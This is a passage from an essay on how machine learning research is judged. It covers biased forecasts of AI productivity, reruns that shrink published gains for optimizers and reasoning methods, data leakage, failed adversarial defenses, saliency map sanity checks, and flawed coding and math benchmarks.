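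Most of this error is constant bias. The average forecast was about 41 points too high, which adds 0.41², or 0.17, to the Brier score. Subtracting 41 points from every forecast would lower a score of 0.40 to about 0.23. That is still worse than 0.20, because the remaining differences between forecasts contain more noise than information.

Coauthors share the optimism but do not always agree on which of their joint papers is better. When two people had written the same two papers and each ranked one above the other, they disagreed 32 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Authors disagreed with the conference's decisions about as often, at 34 percent.

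These forecasts are about what reviewers will decide, not whether a claim is true. Authors also have a reason to exaggerate if they suspect reviewers might see their answers, although the organizers promised that reviewers wouldn't. Authors gave only 27 percent of the possible answers, and less confident authors may have been less willing to reply.

### Whether AI tools speed up programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the research organization METR that tested predictions about how AI affects developers' speed. The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on large software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose the tasks on which developers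 could use AI. They also described the trial to 54 machine learning experts and 34 economists and asked them to predict the result, paying them more for more accurate predictions.

| Change in completion time with AI | |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Developers' estimate afterward | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

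The 95 percent interval for the measured slowdown runs from 2 to 39 percent. Averaging the predictions of 54 machine learning experts did not give a figure close to that range. The economists, despite their different training, made almost exactly the same error. The experts answered only one question, so their answers can't show whether they overestimate AI tools in general or were wrong only about this case.

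The developers made a forecast for every task, so the parts of their error can be separated. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. The developers also had some idea of where AI would help. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected the largest benefit, and the slowdown grew as the expected benefit shrank. Their main error was therefore a constant bias about AI, although they had useful knowledge about individual tasks.

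Doing the tasks did little to correct the developers' opinion: they still believed that AI had saved them 20 percent of their time. A likely reason is that they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, and never saw how long it would have taken the other way.

Better tools have since brought the results closer to the forecasts. METR began a second trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. For ten of the original developers, METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced completion time by 18 percent, with an interval from a 38 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase. For 47 new developers, the estimated reduction was 4 percent, with an interval from a 15 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase. The 24 percent reduction that the original developers forecast for early 2025 falls within the first interval.

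The real benefit of AI in the second trial was probably larger than measured, because some developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made people choosier. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found that AI reduced task time by 12 percent where developers had expected it to help a lot, compared with 6 percent overall. This is further evidence that developers can tell which tasks suit AI.

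In early 2026 METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including researchers, engineers and academics. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. When METR (2026) asked about the value of their work, the median answers were that AI increased it by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on the wording. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They knew about the first trial and may have adjusted their answers because of it. They may also have adjusted too much, or do work that AI helps with less. The survey didn't measure outcomes, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

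### Whether the direction depends on the question

Some forecasts of AI progress have instead been too low. In 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt asked professional forecasters how well AI models would do by mid-2022 on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. As Steinhardt reports in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022), the forecasters predicted a score of about 12.7 percent, but the best model reached about 50 percent.

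The same experts could be too optimistic about individual ideas and too pessimistic about the field's progress, because a field can advance quickly even when most of its ideas fail. Suppose experts think that one idea in four will work and that the field will try 20 ideas in a year, when in fact one in 20 will work and the field will try 200. They expect five successes, and the field produces ten. If each success improves results by 10 percent and the improvements compound, the experts expect results to improve by a factor of 1.1⁵, or about 1.6, but the field achieves 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6.

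It is too early to call this a general rule. The reviewers in the ideation study were not overly optimistic about human ideas, and the NeurIPS authors were judging work in which they had a personal stake. The METR trial tested one set of tools at one time, and tools improved soon afterward. The MATH forecast covers one benchmark over one year and came from professional forecasters, who may have known less about the field than machine learning researchers.

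Still, the examples show the risk of applying a correction from one kind of question to another. People expected too much of AI in the METR trial, but someone who assumed they always do and lowered the MATH forecast accordingly would have made it less accurate.

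## Rerunning published comparisons

When researchers rerun published comparisons with equal tuning and enough repetitions, the new method's advantage usually shrinks. In one study, several methods that were supposed to train language models twice as fast turned out to be at most 1.4 times as fast. All the reviewers of a paper see the same inflated number, so those who believe it make the same error.

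### Tuning the old method as carefully as the new one

Before comparing a new method A with a baseline B, researchers pick settings for both, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Suppose A and B are equally good, and their scores vary across choices of settings with a standard deviation of one point. If the researchers try 20 choices for A and keep the best, but try only one for B, A will win by 1.87 points on average. If they try 20 for each, the average difference is zero.

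In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in research on optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a language model's parameters during training. To measure a rival's speedup over AdamW, the standard optimizer, they divided the amount of text AdamW would need to reach a given loss (a measure of prediction error) by the amount the rival needed. They tuned AdamW and ten rivals separately on models with 130 to 520 million parameters, changing one setting at a time until no further change helped.

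Earlier papers had reported speedups of 2 times for Sophia, MARS, Cautious AdamW and Muon, and 1.4 times for Soap. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no optimizer exceeded 1.4 times. Sophia gave no significant speedup on the small models tested, and the group that includes MARS and Cautious AdamW averaged less than 1.2 times. Muon and Soap were about 1.3 times faster, but their speedup fell to about 1.1 times on models with 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, Muon's model scored no better than AdamW's on a set of ten benchmarks.

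Much of the new optimizers' original advantage over AdamW came from AdamW's learning rate, which many papers had copied from the recipe for OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3. Changing only this setting made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model, a speedup as large as most papers had claimed for the new optimizers. Papers on Sophia, MARS, Cautious AdamW and other optimizers all used this recipe, so comparing them with one another would not reveal the error they shared. The Soap paper was among the few that had tuned AdamW separately, and its claim came closest to the new measurement.

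The error could also be innocent. Sophia's inventors tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their code did not fully shuffle the training data. Wen and colleagues found that this made AdamW's best learning rate look much lower than it normally is. If a reviewer had asked whether the baseline was tuned, Sophia's inventors could have truthfully said yes.

Speedups are especially sensitive to tuning because a small change in loss corresponds to a large change in computing cost. If the loss L falls with computing power C as L ∝ C^(−α), then for small changes

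ΔC/C = −(1/α) × ΔL/L

*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen et al., 2025) notes that α, the exponent relating loss to compute, can be as low as 0.05 for language models. At that value, a tuning mistake that raises the baseline's loss by 2 percent makes the new method look about 40 percent more compute-efficient.

People who rerun a comparison can make the opposite mistake and tune the new method badly. Qiu and colleagues scaled the settings of Muon, Soap and a third optimizer, Shampoo, according to a theory of how such settings should change with model size. All three stayed about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. With incorrect scaling, the advantage quickly disappeared as models grew. Wen and colleagues chose the settings for their largest models by extrapolating from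 smaller ones, and they describe fully checking those settings only for AdamW. The 1.1-times speedup they measured may therefore be too low, although the 1.4 that Qiu and colleagues found is still well below 2.

The result of a rerun also depends on the conditions tested. Semenov and colleagues compared optimizers at about the same time and found that MARS beat Muon. Wen and colleagues think this is mostly because that group's most thoroughly tuned experiments processed much less text per training step. Both rankings may be right for the conditions each group tested.

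### Noisy tests and mismeasured starting points

Even with equal tuning, a score depends on chance. Language models choose their words partly at random, and a number called a seed determines the random choices in a run. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured how much scores vary with the seed on popular mathematics tests. One of them, AIME 2024, has 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model from DeepSeek, averaged 28.7 percent on this test, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points across seeds.

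If two equally good models have that much variation and researchers run each once, the new one will look at least 5 points better nearly a quarter of the time. The old one will look that much better just as often, so using few seeds doesn't by itself favor either model. Researchers introduce bias if they run the new model five times and report its best score, which exaggerates its performance by an average of 1.16 standard deviations, or 5.6 points.

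Other choices can change scores just as much. On AIME 2024, the same model's score differed by up to 8 points between computer clusters. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, shifted scores by up to 15 points across the tests.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models under uniform conditions, using ten seeds on the smallest tests. Several groups had tried to improve DeepSeek's R1-Distill models by reinforcement learning, which here means rewarding a model for correct answers. The Open-RS paper had reported gains of 10 to 15 percent on several tests, but in the retest its three models averaged 28.9, 31.3 and 29.7 percent on AIME 2024, not significantly above the original model's 28.7. Hochlehnert and colleagues also found no significant improvement in STILL-3 or Light-R1. II-Thought and FastCuRL improved modestly on AIME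 2024, but the gains mostly did not carry over to the 2025 exam. Only DeepScaleR made robust gains, scoring 37.0 percent on the 2024 exam and 30.3 on the 2025 exam, where the original model scored 22.3.

Their verdict on STILL-3 may be too harsh. It averaged 34.7 percent on AIME 2024, 6 points above the original. With ten runs per model, the standard error of that difference is √((5.5² + 4.8²)/10), or 2.3 points. The gain is 2.6 times the standard error, so seed noise is an unlikely explanation. But a gain on these 30 questions may not extend to others, and on the 2025 exam STILL-3 was only 1.7 points ahead.

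Some gains remained. Models trained on worked solutions from stronger models improved consistently. One of them, OpenThinker, scored 30.5 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 12.3 percent for the standard model of the same size and family.

In 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models and found that most reported much lower scores for models before this training than other researchers had measured. One of these papers, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that training a model with random rewards raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, by 21.4 points, from about 49 percent. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3 percent for the same model before training. If the trained model's score stayed at about 70 percent, the gain would fall to roughly 6 points.

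That subtraction mixes scores from two different test procedures, though. A better procedure might also raise the trained model's score, so the gain might remain. Researchers would need to test both versions the same way, which is one reason Chandak and colleagues ask authors to release their trained models. They suggest the gains may come from models learning in training to present answers in the format the test requires, which better prompts could achieve without training. The critique isn't fully independent of *A Sober Look*, since it uses that study's scores and Prabhu worked on both.

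Some of the surprising claims may also be true only under certain conditions. *Spurious Rewards* itself reported that the effect often failed to appear in other model families. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, attribute such conflicting conclusions to how well a model already suits the task.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026) repeats experiments on methods for making language models state fewer falsehoods, with mixed results. FactAlign improved on its starting model, as originally reported. KnowRL behaved as reported but earned lower rewards in training, and with the released learning rate it collapsed into refusing to answer. FAITH's gains reappeared on two of four datasets and were on average a fraction of the published size.

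### The same problems in older fields

Machine learning researchers have been finding these problems for years. *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (Henderson et al., 2018) found that one algorithm with identical settings gave clearly different results on two groups of five random seeds. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic et al., 2018) found that most versions of a popular kind of image generator reached similar scores after enough tuning. *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Dacrema et al., 2019) reported that only seven of 18 new recommender systems could be reproduced with reasonable effort, and that simpler methods often beat six of those seven. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave et al., 2020) reported that years of supposed progress in teaching models which items are similar had produced only marginal gains.

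Baselines can also be weak because researchers choose an outdated or inefficient method. In 2024 McGreivy and Hakim reviewed papers that use machine learning to solve the differential equations of fluid flow. Of 76 papers claiming to beat a standard numerical method, 60 used a weak baseline, for instance one that was slower than the best available method at the same accuracy.

### Do reruns raise gains as often as they lower them?

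If the errors in published gains were purely random, reruns would raise gains about as often as they lower them. Fourteen of the recent methods described above have both a published claim and a rerun (five optimizers, six reasoning projects and three factuality methods). Three of them roughly held up: Soap, DeepScaleR and FactAlign. The other 11 produced smaller or less reliable gains. These 11 results are not independent, because several of the optimizer papers used the same badly tuned AdamW.

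A larger count compares raw scores rather than gains over a baseline. In *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing*, Belz, Shimorina and colleagues (2021) collected 513 pairs of original and rerun scores from attempts to repeat experiments under the same conditions. The two scores were identical in 77 pairs. The rerun was worse in 258 and better in 178, so 59 percent of the scores that changed got worse. If the pairs were independent, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. But the scores came from only 34 pairs of papers, and scores from the same paper tend to rise or fall together, so the evidence is weaker than this probability suggests.

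Random error in reruns is also more likely to lower a method's score than to raise it, because someone who misreads a paper or introduces a bug will usually make the method work worse. This could explain some of the lower scores even if the originals were accurate. A mistake in setting up the baseline would instead increase the method's measured gain, but researchers rerunning a comparison may make fewer of these mistakes if they know the baseline better than the new method.

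The count may be skewed if people choose suspicious claims to rerun. Chandak and colleagues examined papers that had caused surprise, and Hochlehnert and colleagues began with conflicting results in their field. Wen and colleagues chose optimizers mainly because they were popular, recent or representative, but large claims help make a method popular. McGreivy and Hakim's 76 papers are better evidence because they come from a systematic search. Belz and colleagues also describe a study by Wieling and colleagues that selected ten papers at random from those with available code and data. It produced 60 identical scores, 22 worse ones and 12 better ones. The direction is the same as in the larger count, though a split of 22 to 12 could easily be chance.

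### How selection exaggerates gains without any bias

Another objection is that reruns would usually lower published gains even if every measurement were unbiased. Suppose a method has a true gain of zero, and measuring it adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Researchers publish only results above 1.645, the usual cutoff for significance at the 5 percent level. Then 5 percent of the measurements appear in print, and their average is the height of the normal curve at the cutoff divided by the area above it:

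0.1031 / 0.05 = 2.06

A selection effect therefore gives a useless method an average published gain of 2.06 standard deviations, even though no one measured anything wrongly.

The same assumptions determine how often a rerun gives a smaller gain than the published one. Let F be the chance that a measurement falls below the cutoff. With probability F, the rerun falls below the cutoff and is smaller than the published result. Otherwise both results are above the cutoff and come from the same distribution, so the rerun is smaller half the time. The total probability is F + (1−F)/2, or (1+F)/2. The table gives the results for several true gains, measured in standard deviations of the noise.

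| True gain | Results published | Average published gain | Reruns that give a smaller gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 2.06 | 97.5% |
| 1 | 26% | 2.25 | 87% |
| 2 | 64% | 2.59 | 68% |
| 3 | 91% | 3.17 | 54% |
| 4 | 99% | 4.03 | 50% |

Selection can therefore explain the split that Belz and colleagues found. An F of about 0.18, meaning that researchers leave out fewer than one result in five, is enough for 59 percent of changed scores to get worse. Belz and colleagues suggest selection as a reason why results get worse when an experiment is repeated under different conditions. They find the decline under the same conditions harder to explain, but it could have the same cause if the original researchers reported their luckiest runs.

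Researchers can separate selection from unequal tuning by first repeating the original comparison with only the seeds changed, and then tuning the baseline. If the gain disappears in the first step, it was probably luck and selection. If it disappears only after they tune the baseline, the comparison was unfair. The AdamW case looks like unequal tuning, because changing one setting made the baseline about twice as fast. Repeating the original experiments with the same learning rate would probably have reproduced much of the claimed speedup, so a reviewer who asked only for more seeds would have been falsely reassured.

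A judge who believes an exaggerated gain might be biased or just badly informed. One who knows that researchers publish selectively but still takes a gain of 2.06 at face value is reasoning badly. However, knowing about selection isn't enough for a judge to work out how much to subtract, because the right amount depends on how many of the methods researchers try actually work.

Suppose methods that work have a true gain of 3, and the rest have a true gain of 0. If half of all attempted methods work, about 5 percent of the published ones are useless, but that rises to 51 percent if only one in 20 works. A reviewer can't tell from the paper what share of attempted methods work, and usually can't see how many runs the authors discarded or how long they spent tuning each method. A judge who knew that share could be right on average, but would still overrate some papers and underrate others.

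Bias and missing information both cause systematic error, but they need different remedies. If authors had to report every run and how much they tuned each method, poorly informed judges would do better, but biased judges might ignore the information.

Reruns can't show whether judges' errors are systematic or random, because they test papers, not readers' beliefs. A reviewer can accept a paper while assuming that the real gain is half as large. The people who pay for training do seem to discount published claims. Wen and colleagues note that most developers of large language models kept using AdamW despite repeated reports of large speedups from other optimizers. The notable exception, the developer of Kimi K2, used a variant of Muon, which was one of the best optimizers in the rerun.

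### Failed reproductions and false claims

Broader surveys partly avoid the problem of targeting papers that already looked suspicious, but most measure whether somebody could reproduce a result, not whether the claim was true. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) describes Raff's attempts to implement 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 without looking at the authors' code. Raff chose the papers out of personal interest and reproduced 162 of them, or 63.5 percent.

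A paper could succeed by Raff's standards even if its published gain was the wrong size. Raff generally required that at least 75 percent of a paper's claims hold up, but accepted a 300-fold speedup where the paper had claimed 700-fold. For comparisons between algorithms, Raff required only that the new method nearly always keep its published rank. A paper claiming that Muon is twice as fast as AdamW could pass on rank alone even if Muon was only 1.1 times as fast.

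The 93 failures don't prove the papers were wrong either. Success was most strongly related to readability, which Raff measured by how many readings it took to implement the method. It was also related to whether the paper gave its settings and whether the authors answered questions, but not to the year of publication, so there is no sign that the problem was getting worse. In more than one case, Raff's version worked better than the original.

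AI agents now make much larger surveys possible. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) had four agents each try once to reproduce a central result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. Only 73 of the 400 attempts succeeded. The best agent reproduced 41 percent of the papers released with code, data and trained models. No agent got above 15 percent on papers without released code.

Many of these failures were clearly the agents' fault. One agent reproduced 27 papers and another only ten, so the weaker agent failed on at least 17 papers that the stronger one reproduced. The most common error was implementing the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In another 76 attempts, the agent ran the experiment faithfully but missed the published result by more than the allowed margin. Salunkhe and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the agent, the random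 seed, the hardware or the paper was responsible. They left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of the cost, so stronger agents might do better.

Better documentation makes a rerun more likely to succeed without changing whether the paper's claims are true. *ReproBridge* (2026) reports that, in tests on 36 papers, improving the code and materials released with a paper raised four models' average success rates by 7 to 21 percentage points. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) finds that replication succeeds more often when the data is well documented. Shared code also helps, even if it is incomplete or poorly documented.

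Missing materials are common. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, had an AI system compare the claims and code of 100 randomly chosen papers. Authors had released code for 87 of them, but only eight had code that the system could find for every result it tried to trace. The system also found many places where the code did something different from what the paper described. These gaps make it harder to find out how a paper's authors treated the baseline, but they don't show that the results were wrong, because the researchers did not rerun the experiments.

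Headlines about such surveys can easily make claims look false when the files needed to check them were only missing. In July 2026 a company called SAI used its AI reviewing system to check all 168 papers that ICML had chosen for talks that year. Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese press report, says that SAI completed 105 reproductions and confirmed more than 80 percent of the claims in only eight of them. In 34, it confirmed more than 40 percent. But many of the failures involved code that wouldn't run, missing files or software no longer available. The median cost of fully reproducing one paper was about $8,900, so few reviewers could attempt it.

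The largest effort did try to identify false claims. During a 19-day event in the summer of 2026, 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 ICML papers. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that an automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51 percent of the papers, fully confirmed 266 papers, and found at least one false or contested claim in 23 percent.

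That 23 percent is the share of papers with at least one false or contested claim. The participants' agents extracted 35,908 claims, about 16 per paper. If each affected paper had only one such claim, 1.4 percent of all the claims would be false or contested, although many claims remained untested. Some of the errors were real, including a flawed theorem about robustness, and several authors confirmed problems and began corrections.

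The event also produced its own mistakes. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and reviewers later disproved some of the supposed falsifications. Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026) describes a prize for the best falsification or negative result, which may have encouraged people to look for failures. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, the organizers rechecked every claimed falsification.

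## Mistakes that whole subfields shared

People who rerun a comparison can discover an exaggerated gain, but they usually keep the original test, so they can miss errors in it. In some parts of machine learning, the test or the accepted explanation was wrong, and many reviewers passed papers that relied on it. Most of the known errors made methods look better than they were, but some were too pessimistic. For example, a widely feared problem with a famous test set turned out to be minor.

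### Test data that leaked into training

Researchers normally train a model on one part of their data and test it on the rest. Data leakage from the test part usually makes the model's score too high. Suppose a medical study has 1,000 measurements of each of 100 patients, and none of the measurements is related to the disease. If the researchers pick the measurement that correlates best with the diagnosis across all 100 patients, its correlation will be about 0.32 by chance. The correlation will be about as high among the 20 patients they set aside for testing, because those patients helped determine the choice. If the researchers had chosen using only the other 80, the expected correlation in the test group would be zero.

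*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. By May 2024, their running list on the Princeton University website *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 41 reports, affecting 648 papers in 30 fields. The oldest report dates from 2001 and covers 15 studies of family relations, none of which had a separate test set.

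For 20 of the 41 reports, the list also gives the number of papers examined. These reports cover 1,014 papers, and 560 of them (55 percent) had leakage. One survey of legal research accounts for 156 of the 560, and without it the share is 48 percent. The true rate could be much lower, because a survey that found no leakage would not be on the list.

Kapoor and Narayanan also reanalyzed four papers on predicting civil wars. In each, complex models had beaten logistic regression, a much older statistical method. One paper had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, and another had used variables that partly gave away the outcome. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantively better than logistic regression in any of the four.

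According to Princeton University's page, nobody could have caught these errors by reading the papers. Ten more reviewers with the same PDF would also have missed them, because they lacked information rather than because they held a false belief. Such errors can last for years. *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, from AI Snake Oil, describes a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that was cited more than 600 times before anyone found leakage in it.

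Many reviewers in these fields have no research training in machine learning, so the counts are weaker evidence about judges who have it. In the surveys closest to computer science, leakage affected 22 of 30 papers in computer security but 11 of 58 in software engineering.

### Defenses that failed proper tests

Tiny changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it, and researchers have proposed many defenses against such attacks. Testing a defense properly requires attacks designed for it. Many published evaluations used attacks that were too weak, which made the defenses look stronger than they were.

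*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye et al., 2018) defeated seven of nine defenses that ICLR had accepted for that year's conference. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini et al., 2020) then defeated all 13 defenses it selected from recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences. The teams behind 12 of them acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other team did not reply. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) reports that researchers have shown more than 30 peer-reviewed defenses to be ineffective.

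The second round of failures is more revealing because the field had tried to learn from the first. The share of defenses whose authors tested them with specially designed attacks had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. A reviewer who asked whether the 13 defenses had been tested this way would have been told, truthfully, that almost all of them had. But the tests were still too weak, and Tramèr and colleagues built stronger ones without needing new technical tools. Reviewers seem to have shared a mistaken idea of what a good enough test looked like.

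If the 13 defenses were a random sample, the true failure rate would probably be at least 79 percent, since at that rate all 13 would fail only about 5 percent of the time (0.79¹³ ≈ 0.05). But Tramèr and colleagues chose defenses that differed from one another, and kept only one when they expected two to fail in the same situations. They reported every defense they chose, so they did not hide any that survived.

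Most accepted defenses can fail even when reviewers catch most of the bad ones. Suppose authors submit 100 defenses and only five work. Reviewers who accept those five and catch 80 percent of the other 95 will still accept 19 that fail. Then 79 percent of the accepted defenses fail, about the same share as in the ICLR 2018 group. To measure how often reviewers accepted bad defenses, someone would also have to test the rejected ones.

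### Maps that looked like explanations

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's decision. Researchers often judged by eye whether a method for making these maps worked. A map that outlined the bird in a photograph seemed to explain why the classifier had answered "bird".

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tried two ways of removing what a network had learned. They replaced its weights, the numbers it learns during training, with random ones. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, so that the networks memorized their training images but could only guess on new ones. A saliency map that explains what a network has learned should change a lot in both cases.

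Maps from Gradients and GradCAM changed when the researchers randomized the network's weights, but maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. With two other methods, the outline of the bird remained visible after much of the network had been randomized, but the signs of the values, which indicate whether a pixel counts for or against the answer, no longer matched the original map.

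The methods that failed produced maps much like those of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using the network. Outlines tend to fall on the object a person would point to, so the maps look convincing to everyone, and asking more people to look at them would not have exposed the problem.

Adebayo and colleagues did not count how many papers had relied on the failed methods. Their tests can show that a method is useless for debugging a network, but a method that passes may still give wrong explanations.

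There is now a similar dispute about sparse autoencoders, which split a language model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to models with random weights. In many settings, automated ratings of the features' interpretability were about as high as for trained models.

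In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model but fixed part of the autoencoder at random values. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 versus 0.72 for detecting known concepts, and 0.73 versus 0.72 for changing the model's behavior.

It is too early to call this a mistake shared by the whole subfield. The results show that high scores on these measures are weak evidence of meaningful features, but not that the features are meaningless. Some of the field's measures do distinguish trained language models from random ones. In *SAEBench* (2025), autoencoders did significantly better with the trained model on most measures that use labeled examples, although the automated interpretability ratings differed only slightly and the autoencoders did better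 with the random model on one measure.

### A method that worked for another reason

In 2015 Ioffe and Szegedy introduced batch normalization, which rescales the inputs to a network's layers during training to keep their mean and spread stable. It made training faster and soon became standard. Ioffe and Szegedy argued that it works by reducing internal covariate shift, the change in a layer's inputs that occurs as earlier layers learn. The method already had more than 6,000 citations when Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) called this its most widely accepted explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*

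To test the explanation, they reintroduced the shift by adding random noise after each batch normalization layer and changing the noise's mean and spread at every training step. This made the layers' inputs less stable than in an ordinary network without batch normalization. The noisy network still trained nearly as well as one with normal batch normalization, and much better than the ordinary one. The same amount of noise stopped the ordinary network from training at all.

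Santurkar and colleagues then tried a broader definition of the shift, based on a layer's gradient, which determines how training will adjust that layer. They defined the shift as the size of the change in this gradient when the earlier layers are updated, ‖G − G′‖, where G is the gradient before the update and G′ is the gradient after it. If the accepted explanation were right, batch normalization should make this change smaller, but it often made it larger.

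"How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?" proposes that batch normalization makes the loss change more smoothly as the weights change, so training can safely take larger steps. The paper's evidence against the old explanation, that batch normalization works by keeping each layer's inputs stable, is stronger than its evidence for the new one. Its noise experiment shows directly that training can go well without stable inputs. Several other ways of rescaling the inputs also produced both a smoother loss and faster training, but that doesn't prove the smoothness caused the speed.

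Reviewers who believed the old explanation were still right that the method worked. Rerunning the original experiments would have confirmed the faster training without exposing the false explanation, because a benchmark score doesn't test why a method works. Not everyone believed the explanation. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) cites Lipton and Steinhardt's point that nobody had rigorously shown the shift to be the reason the method worked. The 6,000 citations count papers that mentioned or used the method, whether or not their authors believed the explanation.

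### Benchmarks that experts had checked

SWE-bench Verified measures whether AI systems can fix problems in real software. A system gets a description of the problem and writes code, which must pass tests the system cannot see. OpenAI created this version in 2024 because some of the original tests rejected correct solutions. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500.

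Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that many flaws remained. At least six engineers had examined each of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models did not solve consistently, and 59.4 percent of them, or about 82, had serious flaws. One test required a function with a particular name that was not in the problem description. Even if the other 362 problems are perfect, about 16 percent of the benchmark is seriously flawed.

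*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) covers all 500 problems and flags 117 whose tests check for more than the description specifies. It flags 13 percent of the problems that should take an engineer less than 15 minutes and 58 percent of those that should take more than an hour. As models improved and solved the easier problems, bad tests probably caused a growing share of their remaining failures.

Other tests were too lenient. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stricter tests, which rejected about one in five solutions that had passed the original tests. The top-ranked system fell to fifth place, as its score dropped from 78.8 to 62.2 percent. The stricter tests could also be wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that Yu and colleagues had to revise or remove new tests for 53 of the 500 problems before their main evaluation.

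Either independent mistakes or a shared blind spot among the three original reviewers of each problem could explain the flaws found in OpenAI's audit. Suppose a single objection was enough to remove a problem, and that all 1,199 discarded problems were flawed. The reviewers would then have let through 82 of 1,281 flawed problems, or 6.4 percent. Three independent reviewers who each missed 40 percent of flaws would let through the same share, since 0.4³ is 0.064. In that case, a fourth and a fifth reviewer would have caught most of the remaining flaws.

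The replacement benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, is better evidence of a shared mistake. OpenAI had recommended that developers switch to it, but later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 percent of its tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Both benchmarks take their tests from real software projects, where programmers wrote them to check one particular change and not every valid solution. The best models already passed 80.3 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks, so if 30 percent are broken, at least a third of the broken tasks must have counted as solved.

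FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had similar trouble. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem, and Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, had a random sample reviewed a second time. About one problem in 20 needed correction. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The update described in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems.

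If the sample was typical, the second reviewers found only about one error in eight. The comparison is rough, because the set of problems may have changed and the 42 percent may include errors too minor for the second reviewers to count. Still, the later review shows why it is risky to estimate an error rate from a second opinion. If two experts each find 12 percent of the errors, the second will report few problems whether or not the two experts miss the same ones.

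### A feared mistake that was mostly absent

ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs. For almost a decade, researchers compared image classifiers on the same ImageNet test images, and many adjusted their models to score well on them. This raised the fear that part of the reported progress came only from fitting models to those particular images.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked by building a new test set. They took 10,000 photographs from the same website and a similar period, and had online workers select valid images by the original procedure. Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points for most. But the order of the models hardly changed, and the new accuracy closely followed the old one:

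new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

The newest models lost slightly less accuracy on the new images than older models did. They should have lost the most if researchers had gradually fitted their models to the old images. AlexNet, an early neural network, fell from 56.5 to 44.0 percent, while the best model fell from 82.9 to 72.2 percent, so its lead over AlexNet grew from 26.4 to 28.2 points. Recht and colleagues think the new images were a little harder, since they could recover the old accuracies by keeping only the easiest new images.

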